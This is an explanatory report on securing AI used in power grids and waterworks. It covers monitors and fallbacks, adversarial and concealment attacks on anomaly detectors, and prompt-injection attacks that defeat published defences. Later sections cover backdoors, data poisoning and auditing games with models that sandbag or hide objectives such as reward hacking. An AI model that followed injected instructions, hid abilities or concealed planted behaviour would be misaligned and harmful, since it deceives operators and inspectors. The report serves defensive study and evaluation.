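An engineer can add a lower limit and a second fallback that reopens the valve, but each new requirement makes the proof harder and may conflict with the others. On a grid, the practical fallback is usually an older automatic controller or a human operator, and CISA advises infrastructure operators to keep one of these available. The fallback works only while the company maintains the old equipment and its staff practise using it.

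### Systems that are safe on their own

Two monitors can each have a valid proof and still cause an accident together. Suppose one monitor closes its tank's inlet, and the water flows on to a second tank and raises the level there by 0.8 m a minute instead of 0.5 m. The second tank can now overflow, although its engineer made no mistake with the information available.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a partial solution. Each component's engineer states what the component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. If the guarantees cover the assumptions, the engineers can prove properties of the whole system. The first tank's engineer might promise never to divert enough water to raise the second tank's level by more than 0.5 m a minute. Without that promise, the second tank's engineer could lower the tank's limit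 to 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 7.6 m. Neighbouring operators would have to tell each other their limits and what their fallbacks do, but could keep their AI models secret.

Such contracts are hard to write for a whole power grid, where many companies act in their own interest. The RAND simulations of AI on a grid explore what might happen there. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing mathematical game between two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce and bear the cost. Aggregators decide how much demand to serve and earn revenue from it. The researchers measured the performance of the whole grid as

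W = B − C − λ|D − G|,

where B is the aggregators' total benefit, C is the generators' total cost, D is the power that customers use plus what the wires lose, and G is the power generated. The large number λ makes any mismatch between supply and demand expensive.

At each step the program picks one operator at random, and that operator may change its output or demand unless a network fault has cut it off. The operator usually chooses an action with a high payoff, but occasionally a poor one. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(Tu), where u is the action's payoff and a higher T makes poor choices rarer.

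The researchers then gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might provide. They varied the number of these adopters from one to twelve per advantage, and also tried six adopters that all had the same advantage. They ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

| Advantage | How the model represents it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | Adopters can take any possible action, while others can only take actions close to their current one | Good with few adopters, unstable with many |
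| Speed | Adopters get more turns | Stable |
| Reliability | Network faults cut adopters off half as often | Stable |
| Better selection | Adopters choose the best action more often | Stable |

Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. With one adopter of each kind, performance rose slowly and ended at an average of about −15,000, close to the best possible value of roughly zero. With a few more adopters, it rose faster and remained fairly stable. As the number of adopters grew further, more runs fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original game, where every operator has the full choice of actions, no run that reached that level recovered.

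RAND's summary for general readers attributes the decline to confusion among operators without AI, but the working paper gives a more mechanical explanation. An operator with a full choice of actions can make a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong kind, has too little room to adjust, or makes a mistake itself. Operators without AI make only small mistakes, so they keep the grid stable as long as there are enough of them.

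Tapia and colleagues also restricted adopters to small moves but left them their other advantages. Performance no longer collapsed, but it settled at about −970,000, far below the result with a few unrestricted adopters. They suggest a wider but still limited range might do better. Their recommendations include limits on what AI may do, human oversight, and using AI where its mistakes cannot have a disproportionate effect.

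The simulations are better evidence for limiting the size of an AI system's actions than for any claim about AI. The adopters chose by the same rule as everyone else, but the researchers gave them more options. That rule allowed every adopter to make mistakes, so the simulations do not show verified systems failing only in combination. The working paper has had no formal peer review, and its attempt to reproduce the original game's results only partly succeeded. The model also leaves out power-line overloads and failures that spread between substations, so its numbers do not predict blackouts.

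How the number of adopters affects the grid matters most for regulators. RAND wants them to set up sandboxes where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. Testing one company's system at a time could miss the risk of instability, since the simulated grid became unstable only when many operators had AI.

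## How much knowledge of a system helps an attacker

Hard limits on an AI system protect a plant even if an attacker knows everything about the model. The cases for openness, restricted disclosure and graded access depend more on how much each fact about the system helps an attacker. Researchers measure this by attacking the same model several times, assuming a different level of knowledge each time, and comparing the results. Most have used image classifiers, but a few have attacked models that monitor power grids and waterworks.

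### Knowing whether a model has a defence

Fenaux and colleagues measured the effect of disclosing whether a model's owner has defended it against adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 18 models as surrogates and 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models hardened against such attacks. The table gives the targets' average error rates over the nine attacks.

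| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target, so knowing whether the target has a defence helps them. The surrogate's own robustness made no consistent difference.

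Earlier tests used only undefended surrogates, so they underestimated how well transfer attacks work on defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate adds 4.61 percentage points to a defended model's error rate. The best attack with a defended surrogate adds 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio is 2.15.

### The price of announcing a defence

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate what an owner loses by announcing whether its model is defended. In one case, the owner of an ImageNet classifier can run a defended or an undefended model, and an attacker can prepare an attack called VNI-FGSM on a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker's success is the percentage of images the target misclassifies.

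| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the owner announces which model is running, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The attacker then succeeds 58.16 per cent of the time against the undefended model and 36.41 per cent against the defended one. The owner therefore chooses the defended model.

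If the choice is secret, the owner can also make it at random. Let *q* be the probability of running the undefended model. With an undefended surrogate, the attacker's expected success is

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q,

and with a defended surrogate it is

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

The attacker will use whichever surrogate works better, so the owner does best by making the two equally effective. This requires 29.72q = 6.40, where q is the fraction of the time the owner runs the undefended model, so q = 0.2153. The attacker then succeeds 36.07 per cent of the time with either surrogate. Announcing the defence raises that rate to 36.41 per cent, an increase of 0.34 percentage points.

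The researchers repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Announcing the choice left the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, announcing the choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the owner 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

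Fenaux and colleagues take this as a sign that transparency and security generally conflict, since even one small fact helped the attacker. It is credible that such knowledge helps attackers against these models, but the effect is too small to justify much secrecy. A defended ImageNet model misclassifies 28.34 per cent of images without any attack, so most of the 36.41 per cent is ordinary error.

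Ordinary error also explains much of the benefit of mixing, because undefended models make fewer mistakes than defended ones when nobody attacks. If the owner counts only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model in the worked game is the better choice against either surrogate, so the owner would always run it and would lose nothing by disclosing that. Applying the same correction to the published figures for the other cases removes the loss from disclosure in seven of the 11 and leaves a loss of at most about 0.27 points in the rest.

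The owner can also publish the probability of running each model. An attacker who knows that the owner runs the undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time still succeeds only 36.07 per cent of the time. The owner has to keep secret which model is running now, and this random choice serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. If a utility always runs a defended model and the attacker already assumes so, hiding that fact gains nothing. To benefit from secrecy, the utility would have to maintain and test two models, for a benefit of about 34 images in 10,000.

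None of this measures the value of hiding the weights, or of hiding how a defence works.

### What the weights add

To measure how much a model's weights help an attacker, researchers have to attack the same model with and without access to them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) did this with 5,000 ImageNet images and limited perturbations to 4/255, as Fenaux and colleagues did. It counted an attack as successful if the model's answer changed.

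Secrecy did little to protect an undefended model, though the results for defended models were very different. One transfer attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, even though the attacker had no access to its weights or outputs.

| What the attacker has | ResNet-50 with a standard defence | Swin-L, the most robust model tested |
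|---|---|---|
| Weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Queries | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| An undefended surrogate | 2.9% | 1.1% |

An attacker with the weights of the defended ResNet-50 succeeded almost three times as often as one who could only query it, and 15 times as often as one who had only a surrogate model. The last comparison overstates the advantage of having the weights, because the surrogate had no defence. When Djilani and colleagues prepared one transfer attack on a defended surrogate instead, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.5 to 8.2 per cent, almost as high as the query attack's.

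Keeping the weights secret therefore helps most when the owner has already defended the model well. This supports restricting access as an extra layer of protection, but not relying on secrecy alone. The surrogates were also trained on the same public images as the targets. An attacker who cannot obtain a plant's records would have to train a surrogate on other data, and it would probably match the target less closely.

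### Detectors in power grids and waterworks

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph independently, but the readings from a power grid have to agree with one another because voltages, currents and power flows obey physical laws. Results from images may therefore not apply to power grids.

In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) attacked eight kinds of model that look for cyberattacks in grid data. Their main dataset comes from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory and records a test network with two generators and four protective relays. They scored the detectors by macro-averaged F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.50 on this dataset. The table compares three of the eight.

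| Detector | No attack | Transfer attack | About 600 queries per reading | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-kernel classifier | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LightGBM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.10 | not tested |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.09 | not tested |

The quantum-kernel classifier is designed for quantum computers, but the researchers simulated it on ordinary ones. LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the usual white-box method does not work on them. A score near zero means the attack reversed almost every answer.

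An attacker with the quantum-kernel detector's weights could reverse nearly all its answers, and so could an attacker without the weights who sent 600 queries for each reading. A utility that tried only the transfer attack would miss this and conclude that the detector had lost little performance. Hiding the weights of such a detector achieves little unless the owner also limits queries. On a live grid, few attackers could send that many queries unnoticed, and Islam and Shihavuddin treat query access as an upper limit on what a real attacker could do.

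These three detectors were barely better than guessing even before any attack. The researchers therefore also simulated two transmission grids, on which most of the detectors scored 0.98 or more. The query attack reduced all of those detectors to between 0.28 and 0.33, even with much smaller disturbances than before. Random noise of the same size left them between 0.35 and 0.91.

The simulated grids also had a conventional bad-data test, which checks whether the readings are physically consistent. It flagged every set of readings that had been altered without regard to the physics. An attacker who knew how the grid's readings depend on its physical state could pass the test, which flagged consistent false readings no more often than genuine ones. If this attacker also had the detector's weights, the quantum-kernel classifier's score fell to about 0.25 and a small neural network's to 0.30.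 Keeping the readings consistent weakened transfer attacks more than attacks that used the detector's weights. Against tree-based detectors, small disturbances that were physically consistent had only a fifth to a third of the effect of those that were not.

A grid operator may have more reason to protect the network's layout and electrical properties than the detector's weights, because an ordinary consistency check would probably catch an attacker who has only the weights.

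Research on waterworks supports this. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that learn how a plant's sensor readings normally vary together and raise an alarm when they don't fit that pattern. The attacker is already inside the plant's network, has disturbed the process and falsifies readings to hide this. Replaying old readings worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95 per cent of the data, because the old values clashed with the real ones. Attacks that kept the usual relations between sensors required control of far less data. In one dataset, falsifying the readings of four of the 82 sensors cut the share of attacks the detector caught from 68 to 12 per cent.

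One study tested an attacker who knew only that the detector used deep learning. The attacker could not send test queries, because a suspicious query might raise the alarm, and instead eavesdropped to learn what normal readings look like. These attacks worked against three types of neural network. The study also showed on a real industrial testbed that an attacker could falsify readings fast enough to keep up with the process.

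Some grid researchers ignore poorly informed attackers. *QSTAformer* (2025), which presents a model for judging whether a grid's voltage will stay stable, leaves out black-box attacks because of their "limited threat level in power systems". Leaving them out is reasonable when testing a defence against the worst case, but this view of the threat is too optimistic, given what the attacker at the waterworks achieved by eavesdropping.

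Islam and Shihavuddin set each detector to raise false alarms on about 1 per cent of normal readings, then used one transfer attack against all of them. Three detectors flagged 92 to 94 per cent of normal readings, and a fourth caught only 1 per cent of attacks. Staff would notice so many false alarms and might switch the detector off, but they would have no reason to suspect the one that missed the attacks.

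### Attacks designed around a defence

Language models face a different danger, called prompt injection. A control-room assistant that reads outage requests from hundreds of companies might follow an instruction hidden in one of them, such as an order not to report a conflict with another outage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

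Most of the 12 defences had looked almost perfect in their designers' own tests. Designers typically test against a fixed list of known attacks, or use an automatic method that takes no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that learned from earlier failures and an online competition with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

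One defence, Spotlighting, marks the text that the model should trust. A standard set of attacks got past it about 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive attack did so more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the figures were 2 and 96 per cent. Filters that screen text for hidden instructions did little better against adaptive attacks, and the most resistant one failed 71 per cent of the time.

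Tests of a defence called MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing how it works. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, harmless request. If the model takes the same actions again, the instruction for them probably came from the text it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who did not know about this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for those who knew every detail. Secrecy therefore raised the share of blocked attacks from 5 to 24 per cent, though most attacks still succeeded. This effect is much larger than in the image game, where the attacker learned only that a defence existed, but it comes from one defence on one language model.

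Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to defeat. Their percentages do not predict how often a less patient attacker would succeed against a waterworks, and the researchers accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their programs also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, and a vendor could withhold those scores. However, the human participants found successful attacks in every scenario, even with limited information and feedback.

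Weights may matter less to this kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable at present to calculate a harmful text from a language model's weights, and they recommend methods that work on the text directly. Attackers can more dependably use the weights to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but that changes only their own copy, not the one in the control room. Zingg and colleagues nevertheless cite research in which attackers did better with the weights, so a utility should not assume that publishing them is harmless.

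### What an attack test can show

A tester who knows nothing about a defence will usually overrate it. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system. Companies can share this information in confidence.

A poor attack can also mislead testers. In the grid experiments, one query attack that used only the detector's verdicts, not its scores, made the quantum-kernel classifier look like the hardest of the eight detectors to fool. In separate runs from random starting points, the attack's estimate of the disturbance needed to fool the classifier varied from 0.57 to 4.99 units. But random noise of 0.5 units changed 45 per cent of the classifier's answers, so the attack had failed to find much smaller disturbances that would have worked.

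A detector's score also depends on how the test data are chosen. LightGBM scored 0.905 on the main grid dataset when Islam and Shihavuddin drew training and test readings from the same files, but 0.594 when they used separate files for each. In the first test, almost half of the test readings had a near-copy in the training data. A vendor could make a mediocre detector look excellent by truthfully disclosing only the higher score, so regulators and operators need to know the test method as well as the result.

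Even a good attack test is unlikely to hit on the trigger of a hidden backdoor, and it cannot replace a proof.

### What leaks without disclosure

An owner who publishes nothing still reveals something each time the model answers. In model extraction, an attacker collects answers and uses them to build a copy. Suppose the pump monitor with twenty sensors calculated a simple weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b,

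where each *x* is a reading, each *w* is a weight and *b* is a constant. The formula has 21 unknown numbers, so the scores for 21 suitably chosen sets of readings are enough to calculate all of them. A neural network has many more weights and does not follow one straight-line formula, so copying it exactly is far harder. But an attacker who only wants a surrogate does not need an exact copy.

The owner can make extraction harder by hiding the score and showing only whether there is an alarm. An attacker can still hold 19 readings steady and vary the other one to find the level that triggers the alarm. If each query halves the remaining range, ten queries narrow the level down to about a thousandth of the original range, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. On a live system, roughly half of those queries might set off the alarm, which is a strong deterrent, but not to someone who has bought the same monitor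 and tests it at home.

An attacker can use a detector's past outputs instead of querying it. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) describes an attack on a power-grid detector in which the attacker has only local measurements and these past outputs, and trains a substitute to imitate them. A utility should therefore guard its alarm logs, including any copies it sends to vendors and contractors, about as carefully as the model.

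Explanations may reveal more than ordinary answers do. One common kind shows the operator how much a slight rise in each reading would change the output. For the weighted sum above, these numbers are the weights, so a single explanation and its score reveal the whole formula. For a neural network, they are the numbers a white-box attacker calculates to decide which way to push each reading, although they hold only near the current readings.

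Other explanations give the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, for example that the alarm would not have sounded if the pressure had been 0.1 bar lower. An attacker who can falsify the pressure reading by that much can use this change as an adversarial example without having to search for one. Explanations that cite similar past events may also reveal the plant's training records.

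These leaks follow from what the explanations contain, but they do not show how much an attacker would gain at a real plant. Many explanations are only approximate, as Rudin complained. An inaccurate explanation helps the attacker less, but it also helps the operator less, so making explanations vague does not solve the problem. Controlling who sees them makes more sense. Staff in a control room need to know why an alarm sounded, but the vendor does not have to give the same explanation on a public website or to anyone who submits a test reading.

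### An experiment for infrastructure

The experiments so far don't show how much an attacker gains from knowing more about a realistic system, which an infrastructure operator would want to know. The image studies did not involve a physical process, the waterworks study did not let anyone choose a disclosure policy, and *The Attacker Moves Second* compared informed and uninformed attackers on only one defence. A more useful experiment would vary what attackers know about one realistic system and keep everything else the same.

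A simulated power grid would be a practical place to start. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini et al., 2025) presents a set of grid-control tasks for AI systems, designed with power system operators and including some of their safety constraints.

1. They install an AI controller and an AI detector on the simulated grid, together with a bad-data test, a monitor and a fallback.
2. They assign teams of attackers at random to five groups. The first group learns only that the grid uses AI. The second also receives a description of the defences, the third the training data and past outputs as well, the fourth the physical model of the grid, and the fifth the weights.
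3. Every team gets the same time, computing power and number of sensors to falsify. A team that sets off too many alarms has to stop.
4. The organisers measure how much electricity customers lose, because a wrong output that the fallback corrects does no harm.
5. Separate teams of defenders receive the same five packages and a realistic period in which to make repairs. The attackers then try again.

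The last step is essential because disclosure also helps people who want to fix the system. If the experiment counted only successful attacks, secrecy would always look at least as good as disclosure.

The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the effect. To tell success rates of 76 and 95 per cent apart, as in the MELON results, the organisers would need about 53 independent attempts in each group, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of a false finding and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect the 0.34-point difference from the image game, they would need about 314,000 in each group. Human teams could therefore detect a large effect of disclosure but not a tiny one. An operator could probably accept this limit, because an effect too small for the experiment to detect would rarely justify hiding information that staff or auditors need.

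If attackers did much more damage once they had the weights, and defenders could not offset the increase, operators would have good reason to keep the weights secret. If the damage rose sharply in the fourth group, operators should guard the physical model of the grid first. If the monitor prevented serious damage in every group, disclosure would matter much less than keeping the monitor and its sensors working.

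Parts of this experiment have precedents. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes work by Pan and colleagues, who trained an attacking program against the winners of a competition to run a simulated power network. They used both black-box and white-box attacks, and the winning controller became more resilient after being trained against these attacks. But *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such test grids still differ considerably from real ones. The organisers would therefore have to repeat the most important comparisons on a physical testbed, with real sensors and the operators who would have to respond to the alarms.

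## Whether inspection can find a hidden backdoor

Openness and graded access are worth their risks only if inspectors can find a model's flaws. Backdoors are the hardest flaws to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never supply it by chance. Inspectors look instead for other signs in the model's answers, weights or training data. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, no practical inspection can find a backdoor.

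### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few digits of any application and reverse the decision. If h is the model, x an input, and +1 and −1 the two possible answers, the company can calculate a nearby input x′ for which

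h(x′) = −h(x).

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish a model containing it from one that an honest company would have trained. What can be proved about undetectability depends on the inspector's access to the model.

| Inspector's access | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
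| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | Finding a faint pattern planted in random data is hard |

The result for queries relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks each input for a signature and changes its answer only when it finds a valid one. An inspector would have to forge a signature to see the model's answer change, so a utility can't rule out a backdoor by querying a vendor's model, however many queries it sends. An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't find an input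 that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. They apply to networks in which the developer picks the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest developer can instead choose weights that look equally random but contain a pattern that the attacker can exploit with the key. In most modern networks, training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not show that the pattern would survive this, and they describe their construction as a proof of concept. A practical weakness is that the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtraction.

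The white-box theorem also exposes a gap in proofs of training. The developer tampers only with the random numbers, so it could truthfully prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor. To close this gap, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or have several servers generate them jointly, so that a single honest server prevents tampering. Either is easy to arrange for a pump monitor.

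### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an operator can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The method only needs to query the model. It adapts a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

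A simplified case with one temperature sensor shows the idea. An operator wants a risk score for 60 degrees but fears that the vendor has planted a false score there. The true score rises in a straight line with temperature. The operator asks the model about three ordinary temperatures instead, chosen so that 50 + 55 − 45 = 60. If the model returns 110, 120 and 100, the score for 60 degrees must be

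110 + 120 − 100 = 130.

The operator never asks about 60 degrees, so a false score there has no effect. One of the other three scores could also be false, but an accurate model can't be badly wrong on more than a small share of ordinary inputs. The operator can repeat the calculation with other random temperatures and combine the results so that a few false scores have little effect.

The proofs hold whether or not the vendor is honest, but they require the true relationship to be simple: close to a linear or polynomial formula, or in a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. That may be true of some equipment monitors, but it is not realistic for the language that a control-room assistant reads. Where the relationship is that simple, the operator could often train its own readable model, as Rudin recommends, so the method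 is useful mainly when training one would cost more.

A better-known technique, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. The 2022 paper proposed it as a partial defence, which works only if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that it fails against a malicious developer, who can plant false answers for the inputs all around a chosen one, making the average false too.

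### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who doesn't control a model's training can still try data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same for all the model sizes they tested. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

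Training on 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor did not work with only 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model only produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The study shows that planting a simple backdoor takes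 few documents, but it does not show that a dangerous one would survive everything a developer does before release.

An inspector would have to read a very large sample of the training data to have a good chance of finding a poisoned document. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were equally long, the largest model's training data contained about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to read about 1.9 million, and they would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

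Poisoning gives the attacker a weaker secret than control of the training would. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model to recognise triggers only through labelled examples. If the training succeeds, the model has learned the attacker's rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the original backdoor misses 5 per cent of triggers and misfires on 1 per cent of other inputs, the defender can expect about the same error rates. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the original model could not have learned it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

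But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting a backdoor. The result is therefore more useful to a utility that has logs from an incident than to one deciding whether to buy a model. It also assumes that the defender knows how the developer trained the model, which is a reason to give investigators the training pipeline as well as the weights. It does not protect against a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

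### How well detectors work

The largest trial of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis compares a model's weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but did better as models grew.

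Detectors often raised false alarms because clean models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a weakness just like a planted trigger, so the operator would want to know about it, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

Some detectors' excellent scores depended on how reliably the backdoor worked. The evaluators measured detectors by the probability that a backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. In one round with language models, four detectors scored 1 on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In another round, on models that answer questions about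 a text, scores typically fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were less reliable. Difficulty detecting unreliable backdoors may matter less at a substation, where an attacker has few attempts and would want a backdoor that works every time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to reveal the examples that planted the backdoor. It then tests suspicious phrases for other signs, such as unusually predictable output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

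That is a strong result, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem if backdoors are rare. If a utility scanned 1,000 models, one of which had a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones, the utility would get about 50 false alarms and at most one real detection. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works less well on triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and recommends it as one defence among several.

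Ordinary differences in training can also cause a detector to flag a clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that flagged every backdoor in its tests and, at first, no clean models. But those clean models had all been trained the same way. When the researchers varied the training, the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than usual. After a correction, it flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoor in that test. For one family of models, however, the researchers based the threshold for flagging on a single clean model. A utility should therefore ask whether the clean models used to test a detector resemble the model it plans to buy.

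### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In an early game held by Samuel Marks and others in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. The result was encouraging, but the game did not include clean models made to look suspicious.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game, in which inspectors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners produced five models, two of which performed poorly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The inspectors had 160 person-hours to query the models and measure their internal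 activity. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

The inspectors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. A single correct example of a test answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. Removal was easier than detection here, as it was in the theory. The sample is tiny, though, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models that hide their abilities for other reasons may be harder to restore.

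In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human inspectors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

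| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and many answers whose opening words the agent supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

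The three best tools did not need access to the model's weights. An additional language model wrote varied prompts for them, and without that help the same techniques did no better than conversation with the model. White-box tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

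These results weaken the claim that an auditor always needs the weights, but they do not refute it. Many of the 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a backdoor may activate only on one exact phrase. The agent also used evidence poorly, sometimes asking generic questions even when its tool pointed towards the right answer. A skilled human with the same tool might have done better. The better black-box techniques need more access than an ordinary chat window usually gives, but not the weights, so a utility can still act on these results by asking its vendor for that access.

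### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods could suggest where an inspector should look or show why the model acted as it did. The evidence is better for the first use.

A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. One group of AuditBench models secretly opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when a sparse autoencoder drew its attention to features about regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts using black-box tools with varied prompts, and across all the models, sparse autoencoders helped little.

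The tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. An inspector who had only that tool's output might have rejected a model for something it never does.

A feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger may not cause the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch. Inspectors therefore have to change a feature and observe the result before they claim to have found the cause.

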